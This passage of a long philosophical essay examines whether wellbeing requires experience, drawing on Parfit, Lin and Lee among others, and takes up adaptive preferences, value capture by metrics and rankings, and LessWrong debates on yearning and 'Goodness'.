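Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger (on a train, in most retellings) who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger was cured.

Unrestricted preferentism, which counts all of a person's desires, implies that the cure made Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory. The experience requirement would explain why the cure did not benefit him, since it made no difference to his experiences.

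The case shows that a person can want something for its own sake, and be right to want it, even if it isn't good for him. This doesn't threaten welfarism, because the cure was very good for the stranger.

We can also reject the unrestricted theory without accepting the experience requirement. Parfit describes the Success Theory, on which a person's life goes better when his desires about his own life come true, whether or not he finds out. On this theory, the stranger's cure doesn't make Parfit's life better, because it isn't part of his life, but the deception makes the businessman's life worse if he wanted people not to deceive him.

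It can be hard to tell whether a desire is about one's own life. Parfit imagines a parent in exile who can't communicate with his children. The exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children flourish, but Parfit replies that this only redescribes a desire about the children. Similarly, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. If an avalanche kills one of the exile's children and he never hears of it, the Success Theory implies that this is terrible for the child but not bad for the exile.

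Parfit then changes the story. The exile worked hard to give his children a good start, but their lives go wrong partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. One cannot find work because of the education his father gave him, and another becomes a petty thief. One of the exile's strongest desires was to be a successful parent. On the Success Theory, his failure is bad for him even though he will never know about it.

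The same distinction applies to the cave. On the Success Theory, the woman who merely hopes the painting will last gains nothing if it does, because her hope isn't about her own life. But suppose another woman had spent thirty years diverting a stream that would have washed the painting away, and the rockfall sealed the cave just after she finished. If the painting survives, her life's main project has succeeded. So on this theory an unseen painting can affect someone's wellbeing, but only if she has made its survival part of her life.

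Philosophers who hold what Parfit calls the Objective List Theory think that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of bad things include being betrayed and being deceived. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas objective list theorists think people don't want it because it is bad for them. The two theories differ about a businessman who sincerely doesn't care whether his wife's affection is real. On the Success Theory, we have no reason to pity him for the pretence, but an objective list theorist might pity him even more.

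### Wishes about what happens after death

The exile's children might do well until he dies and fail only afterwards. Some who accept the Success Theory would say that this can't harm him, since they ignore the desires of the dead. Parfit thinks they are being inconsistent. The exile wanted to be a successful parent, and that desire didn't depend on whether he would be alive when his children succeeded or failed. His death only ensures that he never finds out, which they have already agreed is irrelevant.

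Ben Bramble argues in the opposite direction. He thinks nothing that happens after a person dies can affect how well off she was, and that the experience requirement explains this, since the dead have no experiences left to affect. That explanation works, but another possible one is that an event can be directly good or bad for someone only if it happens during her lifetime. Under that rule, nothing after death could directly harm a person, but the businessman could still have been worse off, because his family deceived him while he was alive. An objective list theorist can easily accept the rule, since a person's trust can be betrayed only while she is alive. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks fulfilled desires make a life go well, because many of our desires are about what happens after we die.

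People who believe in posthumous harm have to say who suffers it. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, considers a slander that ruins a woman's reputation after she dies. If she no longer exists, the only plausible victim is the person she was before she died. The slander needn't change the past to harm her, since it could already have been true of her while she lived that people would later ruin her good name.

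Suppose a man promised his dying sister that he would finish the dry-stone wall she had been building. Most people think he should finish it even if nobody else wants a wall there. Parfit's Success Theorist can say that finishing it makes her life more successful, and therefore better for her. On Kagan's view, it may improve her life without benefiting her. A hedonist will say that it does her no good, and that he should build the wall because people are happier when they can rely on promises. All three views allow that he should keep his promise, so our approval doesn't show that keeping it benefits her. If we think he owes it to her and not to the general practice of promising, that counts somewhat against the hedonist. But it doesn't settle whether she gains anything, because we can owe people things that do them no good.

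### The sentience argument

A more ambitious argument for the experience requirement begins with the beings that have no wellbeing at all. Here a sentient being is one that is capable of having experiences, though some philosophers use the word only for beings that can enjoy themselves or suffer. The philosopher Willem van der Deijl's argument (2021) goes roughly like this:

1. Only sentient beings have wellbeing.
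2. This fact needs an explanation.
3. If wellbeing consists in experience, the explanation is easy. Things without experiences have nothing for wellbeing to consist in.
4. If wellbeing could differ between beings whose experiences are the same, we would have no comparably good explanation.
5. So we have good reason to believe that wellbeing consists in experience.

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, illustrates the first step with philosophical zombies, creatures that function exactly as we do but feel nothing. In his example, God tells you that you will become a zombie in twenty-four hours. The good news is that you will then live for 900 years, assemble the world's largest collection of your favourite painter's work, and write a book that transforms philosophy. Kriegel expects that if you cared only about your own wellbeing, you would be bitterly disappointed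 and wonder what the good news was. He grants that a zombie who exercises can "fare better" than one who lives on fast food, but only in the way that a corkscrew fares worse when it rusts.

This intuition is strong, but it is only about wellbeing. You might still be glad, for other reasons, that somebody was going to write the book. Kriegel considers five possible explanations of the intuition and finds only two compatible with the experience requirement.

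The reason for step 4 is that most other candidates for wellbeing seem to be available to things that feel nothing. If wellbeing includes health, plants can have it. If it includes getting what one wants, then on some accounts of desire even a thermostat can have it, because it wants the room to be at twenty degrees. Saying that only sentient beings benefit from these things looks like an ad hoc way to avoid that conclusion.

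Eden Lin, who compared the two identical-feeling lives discussed earlier, agrees that there is a difficulty here. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, quotes him asking why one non-sentient being can't be better off than another if one sentient being can be better off than another that feels exactly the same. Lin calls it "implausible and ad hoc" to say that non-sentient beings can have knowledge but can't benefit from it.

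He nevertheless rejects the argument, because a good thing can include an experience without being only an experience. Mutual love, for example, involves feeling something, so a corkscrew can't have it. It also requires being loved back, so the businessman can't have it either, because his wife doesn't love him. If everything that is good for us in itself includes some experience, then only sentient beings can have wellbeing, but two people with the same experiences can still differ in how well off they are.

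Lin's alternative replaces the earlier formula uᵢ = f(eᵢ) with

uᵢ = g(eᵢ, w)

where w stands for facts about the rest of the world, and where those facts count for a person only in combination with something that the person experiences. Take away all the experiences and nothing remains to count. Keep the experiences the same and change w, by making the wife's love real, and the man's wellbeing can change.

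The dispute depends on step 4. Lin and van der Deijl can agree that corkscrews and zombies have no wellbeing but disagree about whether the experience requirement is needed to explain why. Lin only has to show that another explanation is about as good, and the example of mutual love seems to show what one would look like.

One can still ask why everything good for us should include an experience. If even one item on the list doesn't, a being that feels nothing could have it, and the difficulty returns. Lee cites philosophers who argue that knowledge, desire and friendship each require consciousness, but these claims are controversial. He also points out that anyone who thinks several kinds of experience are good for us faces a similar question, which is why all the good things are experiences. This applies to Van der Deijl, who thinks that novelty and self-understanding in our experience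 make life better, in addition to pleasure. A strict hedonist has less to explain, but must say that only pleasure is good for us.

### An audience the violinists never notice

*Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) offers a theory that roughly fits Lin's description. Pallies imagines three violinists playing at a party, so absorbed in the music that they never learn whether anyone listened. Newbie would be thrilled to have an audience but expects to be ignored. Diva takes an audience for granted and would hate not to have one. Paycheck wants her fee and doesn't care whether anyone listens. Pallies judges that if the guests were listening, this was very good for Newbie and made little difference to the others, and that if they weren't, it was very bad for Diva alone.

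On Pallies's theory, something can be good or bad for a person because she is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in it. Taking pleasure in having an audience means having a pleasant experience that represents having one, as Newbie might in a daydream. The pleasure is good for her, but so is actually having an audience, even if she would have felt exactly the same without one. Pallies leaves open whether other things, such as knowledge, are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. But his theory gives pleasure a central place in wellbeing and still violates the experience requirement.

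The theory seems to face the problem raised by Parfit's stranger. Anyone who would be delighted to hear of the stranger's recovery is disposed to take pleasure in it, so the recovery would be good for them even if they never heard about it. By the same reasoning, the painting's survival would be good for the woman who hopes for it. Readers who agree with Parfit will want to add a restriction like his, limiting the theory to things that belong to the person's own life. The violinists would meet this restriction, since the audience was listening to them.

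### What makes a being one for whom things can go well

Lee thinks that philosophers have conflated the question of what makes a being better or worse off with the question of what makes it a welfare subject, a being that can be better or worse off at all. He thinks consciousness makes a being a welfare subject, and he argues that this doesn't commit anybody to thinking that only experiences are good for us. He is sympathetic to the view that everything good for us involves experience, but he thinks it needs its own argument.

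He uses a theory he doesn't accept to show that the two questions are independent. Suppose that satisfied desires are the only thing good for anyone, that thermostats have desires, and that only conscious beings have wellbeing. A satisfied thermostat then has what makes conscious beings better off but isn't better off itself. Lin would call the restriction to conscious beings ad hoc. Lee compares it to a condition on weight. An object's weight depends on its mass, but an object has no weight unless a gravitational force acts on it, and nobody considers that condition ad hoc.

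The comparison shows that such a theory is coherent, but it doesn't make the theory attractive. We understand how gravity turns mass into weight. Lee would need a similar explanation of how consciousness turns a satisfied desire into a benefit, especially when the conscious being never learns it was satisfied. His best suggestion is that a being must have a point of view before anything can be good or bad *for* it. He calls this speculative, though it explains why it sounds wrong to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living.

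Lee means the capacity for consciousness, so a woman in dreamless sleep still counts. He also counts an imaginary creature called Zero, which only ever experiences grey and can't enjoy, suffer, want or know anything. Lee thinks Zero's wellbeing is exactly zero, like a photon's electric charge, rather than undefined, like the electric charge of the number three. Veit disagrees about Zero, because he thinks nothing can go well for a being that can't have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

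Lee's view could lead back to the experience requirement if nothing can be good for a being unless it affects whatever makes that being a welfare subject. Lee says only that this principle deserves consideration. If consciousness is what makes us welfare subjects, the principle implies that the wife's unseen contempt can't harm the businessman, because it never affects his consciousness. The principle would give the experience requirement the deeper explanation it has lacked, but anyone who already believes the businessman was worse off will see his case as a counterexample to it.

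None of this implies that only welfare subjects matter. Lee says that someone could accept his theory and still think that plants are valuable in themselves and that destroying them is bad. The forest that the last man burns might be worth sparing even if it has no wellbeing to lose.

### Desires without consciousness

In 2025 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that some AI systems that use language models to pursue goals could have wellbeing even if they feel nothing. They rely on theories that count satisfied desires or objective goods, and on the principle that anything capable of having such goods is a welfare subject. As Veit recounts in his 2026 reply, they also imagine giving a zombie one unchanging experience, first of a plain white field and then of mild pleasure. They think it absurd that adding this experience should make the zombie's satisfied desires good for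 it. Veit answers that the added pleasure has nothing to do with the zombie's desires. If an AI system felt motivated by its desires and satisfied when they came true, he thinks we would agree that their satisfaction benefited it. This answers the example well but concedes a fair amount, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had concluded that whatever consciousness adds must be connected to the particular things that are good for a being, and Veit now seems to want such a connection too.

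In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen denies that desire theories force us to recognise wellbeing in beings that can't be conscious. But he rejects Lin's view that consciousness is necessary for wellbeing on a modified theory, where a satisfied desire benefits someone only if it involves positive feeling. Mogensen could be right if positive feelings can occur without anyone experiencing them, which Pallies notes some philosophers and scientists suggest. In that case, Lin could not use this theory to explain why only sentient beings have wellbeing.

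### Wellbeing without experience

If Lin's alternative is right, putting it into the welfarist formula gives the value of a world as

V = V(g(e₁, w), …, g(eₙ, w))

The formula now includes facts that nobody experiences, although wellbeing is still the only thing that counts. Two worlds can be identical in everyone's experiences but differ in value because a man's wife loved him in only one of them. A welfarist can therefore say that honesty in a marriage is worth wanting for more than how it feels. Its value would then trace back to someone's wellbeing without tracing back to anyone's experience, which would make the dependence thesis false.

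This result helps the woman who diverted the stream, since the painting's survival may be part of what makes her life a success. But she spent thirty years on it because she thought the painting was worth saving, not in order to have a successful life. If she was wrong about that worth, it is less clear that she succeeded at anything worth doing. The result helps the woman who only hopes even less. Unless something like Pallies's theory makes the painting's survival good for her, a welfarist has to say it is good for nobody, and she will need to reject welfarism as well.

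## The fox's grapes and the step counter: values shaped by surroundings

Anyone who wants to discredit a value by its history has to say which kinds of history discredit one. The process Mill described isn't enough, because it makes people honest as readily as it makes them misers. Two other processes look more suspicious. People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, or come to want whatever someone around them is measuring. Often nobody intends either change, and the person may not notice it.

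### The fox

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a hungry fox sees grapes high on a trellis, fails to reach them, and decides they are too green to eat. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to attack the utilitarian idea of judging a society by how well it satisfies the wants people actually have. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if the grapes are kept from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't reach them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

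Elster calls such a preference adaptive. He argues that the discomfort of wanting something out of reach changes the want without the person noticing. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change their own desires, as the Stoics recommended.

A violinist who loses the use of two fingers might adapt as the fox did and find one day that concerts seem vain and tedious to her. She could instead plan the change, admitting that playing is still worthwhile and that she will miss it, while taking up teaching and working at noticing what is good about it. Elster thinks such character planning tends to make people value their remaining options more, whereas unnoticed adaptation tends to make them value the unavailable ones less.

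The violinist might end up equally content either way, so an observer who looks only at her satisfaction will see no difference. For Elster, the difference is autonomy, because the violinist chooses her new desires if she plans but has no say in them if she merely adapts.

He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. A man who has lived in a city and in a village, and prefers the village because he has tried both, will normally go on preferring it wherever he lives. A man who prefers the city while he lives there and the village while he lives there seems to be responding only to where he happens to be. Elster turns this into a condition on autonomous preferences. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of options that a person might have, and write x P₁ y to mean that she prefers x to y when her options are S₁. Her preferences are autonomous only if there is no x and y for which

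x P₁ y and y P₂ x

The fox prefers going without grapes to eating them while the trellis is too high to reach. If the trellis collapses and he starts eating, his preference has reversed merely because the grapes came within reach. Elster's condition rules out only a full reversal, so it would allow the fox to go from disliking grapes to being indifferent to them.

The test can go wrong in both directions. A man who has spent forty years in prison may have adapted so thoroughly that he would stay if somebody opened the gate. His adapted preference would then outlast its cause, as the motive of Allport's sailor did. In the other direction, a monk who has trained himself out of wanting wine might want it again if a visitor poured him a glass. His preference would reverse even though he had formed it deliberately.

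If we read the fable literally, the fox has also acquired a false belief. He still likes sweet grapes but has persuaded himself that these are sour, so tasting one would correct his mistake. The violinist who now finds concerts tedious may have no false beliefs about them, and it is harder to say what she has got wrong.

A sceptic might suspect something similar of the woman who hopes the cave painting will last. She can never see it, so perhaps she has talked herself into thinking that seeing it isn't the point. Suppose engineers cleared the rockfall. She would probably book a trip, but she could want to see the painting and still hope it lasts. Her preference would have reversed if, once she could visit, she no longer minded whether the painting outlasted its last visitor. If she still minded, the sceptic's explanation would look weak.

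### The widows of Singur

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thinks that people adapt to poverty and subordination, and that measures of satisfaction therefore hide how badly off they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, from the year after the great Bengal famine. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) identifies it as India's first public health survey. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

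Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Sen thought the widows, who belonged to one of the most deprived groups in the region, had come to regard poor health as normal, so he did not conclude that they were healthier.

The figures are striking, but they record how people judged their health, not what they wanted. A widow could think her health ordinary and still want very much to be stronger. She could also have known she was ill but thought it improper to complain to an official. And some of health is a matter of feeling. Sen himself said in a 1992 lecture, which Srinivasan and colleagues discuss, that a headache or nausea is part of the illness, not just a sign of it. A woman who has stopped feeling nauseous has lost that part of her illness, though she may still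 be anaemic.

Sen later made a similar argument about whole states. Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had low life expectancy and poor schools and clinics, but among the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans when compared disease by disease. Sen argued that educated people with access to doctors learn to recognise conditions that others consider a natural part of life.

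Researchers have since tested whether disadvantaged people report less illness, and most of the evidence that Srinivasan and colleagues review shows them reporting more. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2008), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, used national surveys from the 1990s and 2004. People with no schooling had about two and a half times the odds of reporting sickness in the previous fifteen days, compared with people who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey. An earlier analysis of Kerala alone was closer to Sen's view, finding that people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report illness than people in the lowest-spending ones.

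These results count against the simple claim that the poor don't notice when they are ill. They don't rule out the adaptation Sen described, because people without schooling may be so much sicker that they report more illness than others while still underreporting it. Testing this would require comparing people's reports with doctors' examinations of the same people, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that nobody has yet established how the two are linked. The Singur widows therefore illustrate what adaptation might look like, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

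### When adapting is a fault

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Then a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, and they became much more discontented. If we judged the programme by how satisfied the women were soon afterwards, we would have to say it harmed them.

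Nussbaum thinks governments should instead secure a list of central capabilities, the things everybody should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from assault. A woman who lacks one of these has a claim to it even if she has stopped wanting it. But Nussbaum doesn't object to every adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the wish, and are probably better off for it. She judges an adaptation largely by what the person has given up. Elster looked mainly at how the person gave it up, so he and Nussbaum will disagree about someone who gives up an entitlement through deliberate, clear-eyed character planning.

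Donald Bruckner's 2009 article *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. People form most of their ambitions with some idea of what is open to them. A girl who grows up by a harbour and wants to build boats might have wanted to breed horses if she had grown up on a plain, but that doesn't make boatbuilding a mistake for her. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses them. If the violinist who drifted into teaching thinks about how it happened and is glad that she teaches, her preference has as much authority as any other.

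This seems right about the boatbuilder, but it is less reassuring about a woman who learned from childhood that wives eat last. She would reflect on the custom using the same ideas that led her to accept it, so her endorsement may be one more adaptation. The disowning test has the same problem. Bruckner's defenders can fairly reply that if her own considered judgment doesn't determine what she should want, an outsider's judgment will.

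Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to let outsiders raise the question without answering it for her. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive when it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
3. We would expect her to change it after scrutinising it and living under better conditions.

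The last condition resembles Elster's test, except that he imagines one new option becoming available and Khader imagines the person's circumstances improving generally. Her test therefore works better for people like the wife, who would be unlikely to change a lifelong habit after being offered one good dinner. It is also harder to apply, because it requires predicting a life nobody has observed.

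Khader denies that such preferences usually show a failure of autonomy. The wife who eats last may want more food but have correctly concluded that demanding it would lose her the support of her husband's family. If so, she is choosing the best of her bad options, and those options need to change. Khader therefore recommends that aid workers treat an apparent adaptive preference as a reason to ask the woman what she wants, not as permission to overrule her.

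Nussbaum and Khader both judge adaptation by a standard other than how people feel. A hedonist can reply that we would reach the same judgments by counting all of a person's feelings over her lifetime. Malnourished women fall ill and die young, so they lose happiness overall even if they are content now, and the government programme may have made them happier in the long run. This reply works well for hunger and violence, but less well for a gifted girl whose parents keep her out of school, who stops wanting to go, and who lives happily to ninety keeping bees. If she would have been equally happy as an engineer, the hedonist has to say that she herself lost nothing. Nussbaum would say that her parents deprived her of something she was entitled to. Readers who thought Molly's real life was better than Polly's simulated one will probably side with Nussbaum, although the beekeeper's life, unlike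 Polly's, was real.

### Steps and rankings

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative who took a long holiday in Europe with two old friends. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners with them. But both friends wore a FitBit, a wristband that counts steps. They refused the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear number for their steps but no comparable measure of an evening with a friend.

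He calls this value capture, and he defines it by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully worked out, or is still developing such values.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit statement of some value, typically a simplified, standardised or numerical one.
3. That statement, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in the relevant part of life.

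His main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the law school rankings published by the magazine *US News & World Report*. American law schools used to pursue different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers, some concentrated on scholarship, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants had to find out about these differences, which often made them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The rankings depended mostly on the grades and test scores of incoming students and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that focused on a mission the formula didn't measure fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their old missions.

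The administrators may have followed the rankings without changing their values, because they would have lost money and students otherwise. Nguyen thinks the applicants are the clear case of capture. Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among prospective students and found that most seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed that they should attend the best school that would admit them, and that the magazine's rankings determined which was best. Many were too young to have had firm values for the rankings to replace. Nguyen includes such cases because people can also adopt a ready-made goal instead of working out their own.

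It is hard to know how many of these applicants were captured. Employers look at rankings, so a student who wants a good job has reason to talk about them constantly, and people who spend evenings on law school forums may be unusually preoccupied with prestige. A case involving governments avoids the first problem. When the United Nations began publishing its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, the committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen reports, governments still became intensely interested in moving up the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on their position. They may still have wanted the prestige of a higher rank.

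### Using a measure without being captured by it

A person can wear a step counter and consult rankings without being captured. Nguyen imagines wanting to be fit in a sense that is difficult to put into words, which includes feeling good in his body and losing the stiffness from too much time at a laptop. That is hard to aim at on a busy Tuesday, so he aims at a number of steps. After a few months he asks whether he feels better and whether his body works better. If not, he drops the target or adds others. An applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may need a prestigious degree to have any influence. She pays attention to the rankings but will accept a lower-ranked school that teaches activists well. In both examples the person uses a number to pursue a fuller aim, and revises or abandons that number when it no longer helps.

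The distinction can be hard to apply to other people, and even to oneself. Nguyen describes academics who would still say, if asked, that they care about truth and understanding, but who judge each article's success by its citation count and write the next one accordingly. Their stated values haven't changed, but they now apply them by citation count. He has also heard from many people who started wearing a FitBit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that purpose. Asking people what they value would therefore miss a good deal of capture, and asking when they last checked the measure against anything else is more revealing.

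Capture can also be voluntary. People buy step counters because they expect the numbers to motivate them, and the numbers often do. Nguyen's definition covers willing customers as well as victims of brainwashing, and his criticism of capture doesn't depend on coercion. He compares the customer to someone who accepts a software licence, consenting to the whole package but having no control over what it contains. A person who adopts step counts as her goal can't change what the wristband counts as a step, and it doesn't count time spent canoeing.

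Nguyen also sees nothing wrong with getting values from other people. Everybody gets them from parents, teachers and friends. A friend taught him to hear what is exciting about live jazz improvisation, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had loved exactly what she loved in it and nothing else. He started from her enthusiasm and developed his own taste. The captured person, by contrast, adopts a value from outside without adapting it. This limits the corruption diagnosis. A critic can't discredit somebody's love of wild places by pointing out that her grandmother taught it to her, since that standard would discredit nearly every value.

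### What a ready-made value costs

Nguyen says that many people feel an intuitive horror at value capture, but that it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it. His answer draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value partly by taking up a goal, living with it for a while, and seeing whether they are absorbed or bored. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale, and he was miserable. Then he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home from trips rested and happy. He adds that other climbers thrive on the difficulty scale. He learned from his feelings that the goal was wrong for him, and he could act on them because he was free to change it.

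Captured people don't make this adjustment, and the goals they adopt are unlikely to suit them by luck, because large institutions need measures that strangers can apply the same way everywhere. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the land an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide would have given them roughly equal livings, but only local people could say how big a hide was. A distant official can manage acres much more easily, although ten acres of marsh provide much less of a living than ten acres of good soil. Step counts and grade averages are more like acres, because they leave out local detail so that institutions can compare them and add them up.

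People adopt such measures anyway, partly because having a clear goal is pleasant. In ordinary life you often can't tell whether you are succeeding, and it is even harder to explain why a particular old comedy or a cabbage casserole means so much to you. Someone who wants more followers always knows how she is doing, and everybody understands what she wants. Nguyen also accepts that the drawbacks are sometimes worth accepting. Countries that want to cut carbon emissions need a shared target, and it hardly matters whether that target suits anyone's personality.

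He says his central argument is instrumental. Adjusting our values is good, he argues, because it gives us values that make our lives go better, which he is willing to describe as making them emotionally richer and less listless. He leaves open whether control over our own values is also good in itself. A hedonist could therefore accept nearly everything he says about John and Shelley. The argument also implies that little is wrong with capture when the captured value suits the person, as with a lonely man who becomes cheerful and sociable by walking around the park to raise his step count.

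The evidence that capture makes people unhappy is weaker than the evidence that it happens. Nguyen mentions people who keep walking when their knees hurt, and academics who chase prestigious journals with work that bores them. These believable examples show that capture can leave people worse off. The rankings research, as he reports it, describes what applicants came to care about but doesn't measure whether they enjoyed their lives less as a result.

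### Why corruption is not the same as making people unhappy

Adaptation can make people feel better, since Elster thinks its only function is to relieve the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Capture can make them feel worse, yet many of us suspect that something has gone wrong in both cases.

Defining a corrupted value as one that fails to serve experienced wellbeing would miss some corrupted values and condemn some uncorrupted ones. The fox's new preference would count as sound because it spares him a useless disappointment, and so would the beekeeper's loss of interest in school. The values of an applicant who was delighted all her life to have attended the third-best law school in the country would also count as sound, even if she had never asked herself what she wanted from a legal education. But suppose a man who has thought carefully about honesty tells his brother an unwelcome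 truth, and both are lonelier for it until they die. The definition would count his honesty as corrupted, when at most he was wrong to speak.

A hedonist could accept all these verdicts and say that a contented fox has no problem. That is consistent, but it makes the corruption diagnosis redundant. If "corrupted" means "does nothing for anyone's experience", then calling the woman's concern for the painting corrupted only restates the dependence thesis, which she rejects. It doesn't explain how she came by her concern or why she should doubt it.

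A useful definition therefore has to refer to how a value arose, or to how the person now holds it. Researchers who worry that AI systems will change what their users care about have recently attempted such definitions. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that human values really do change over a lifetime, because people keep meeting situations on which they had no view. She distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes by how far the person directs the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, contrast changes that a person would endorse on reflection with drift caused by pressure or manipulation, including drift towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. They also describe how a new value can improve on an old one from the person's own point of view. It might correct an omission or explain when each of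 two conflicting values should give way, as respect for the listener might explain when to be frank and when to be tactful. The two approaches can give different results for the step counter. Its owner could take it off on any day, so Ammann's criterion seems to permit the change, but the owner might well be dismayed if she thought about the dinners she had cancelled. An endorsement test has the same difficulty here as Bruckner's, since people may reflect with values that have already drifted.

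The fox and the couple on holiday both have opinions that have stopped responding to what the thing is like. The fox's opinion of the grapes depends on the height of the trellis and would be the same however sweet they were. John and Shelley judged a night at the opera by how far they would walk, regardless of how good the singing was. A hedonist and a critic of hedonism can both call this a defect, because they can agree that sweetness and good singing matter while disagreeing about why.

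By this standard, the woman's concern for the painting looks healthy. She would presumably care less if she learned that it was a forgery from the 1950s, so her concern responds to what the painting is like. Her concern would not look healthy if she had found the painting on an official list of five-star monuments and would stop caring when the committee took away a star. A hedonist who still thinks she is mistaken will need an argument different from those based on the fox and the step counter.

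## The addict, the gay man and the brainwashed professor

To judge whether an outside process has corrupted a person's values, we first need a way to find out what those values are. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, suggested looking at what the person yearns for. His post started a long argument on the forum LessWrong, partly about whether a value that other people put into someone can be that person's own.

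### Yearning and "Goodness"

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks we can't find out what we value simply by introspecting. We sometimes believe we care a great deal about something and later realise we hardly care about it. His method is to imagine the thing and notice how strongly we long for it. He feels a strong longing when he imagines a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds or a great night of dancing, and sometimes a weaker one when he imagines sitting alone on his balcony watching the city.

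He contrasts values in this sense with "Goodness", which is roughly whatever people tell one another they should value. As a child he learned from parents, teachers and films that it was good to share, to follow rules and not to pick his nose. Some of these messages help people trust each other, but others seem to mainly make children easier to manage. In one of his examples, values and Goodness conflict for a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. The condemnation usually doesn't change his desires, but makes him ashamed, or lonely because he has to hide them.

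Wentworth recommends attending to what you and other people actually value instead of using Goodness as a guide, but he warns against doing this recklessly. He imagines a man named Albert who acts on whatever he yearns for at the moment and ends up broke, friendless or in prison. Wentworth would keep many of Goodness's rules because people who ignore them get less of what they want in the long run. In a follow-up post, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he compares Goodness to a religion. An atheist can support laws against theft without agreeing that the ancient Israelites were right to massacre the people of Jericho.

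Wentworth measures values by a feeling, but he doesn't think people value the feeling itself. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, asked him whether our values are the things that trigger our yearning or the yearning itself. Wentworth answered that, loosely speaking, they are the things, and "definitely not the feelings themselves". So if the woman who hopes the cave painting will last yearns when she imagines it intact, on his account she values the painting rather than the yearning.

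Another commenter objected that Wentworth's account can't distinguish the gay man from a heroin addict. When the addict imagines things he might have, he yearns for heroin far more than for anything else, including the things he used to love. His society condemns heroin, just as the gay man's society condemns gay relationships. On Wentworth's account, each man simply has a real value that conflicts with Goodness. The commenter thinks there must be a further difference between them, and that seeing it doesn't depend on approving of homosexuality. The two cases would still seem different if readers replaced homosexuality with some sexual practice they dislike.

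Wentworth could offer the addict the same advice as Albert, since heroin will probably deprive him of other things he yearns for. This is good advice for someone who still longs for those things. But the commenter's addict longs for heroin far more than for anything else, so the best long-term plan for satisfying his yearnings might be to secure a reliable supply.

### Values that other people put there

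Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, thought Wentworth had overlooked the norms that people make their own. He describes a twelve-year-old girl who rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. She also has a special way of arranging her pillows, which she has never mentioned to anyone. Wentworth's distinction easily covers both cases, since she hasn't taken in the message about kindness and nobody taught her to want her pillows that way. But she is also passionate about wearing a crop top with giant sweatpants. She picked this up from older teenagers and celebrities, and she would be insulted if told she was only copying them.

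Wentworth replied that the clothes are among her values if the thought of wearing them excites her in its own right. If the prospect of people liking her is what excites her, then she values popularity and the clothes are a means to it. He doesn't mind that other people gave her the taste. He wants to exclude the person who tries to care about something because everyone says he should, but never feels anything.

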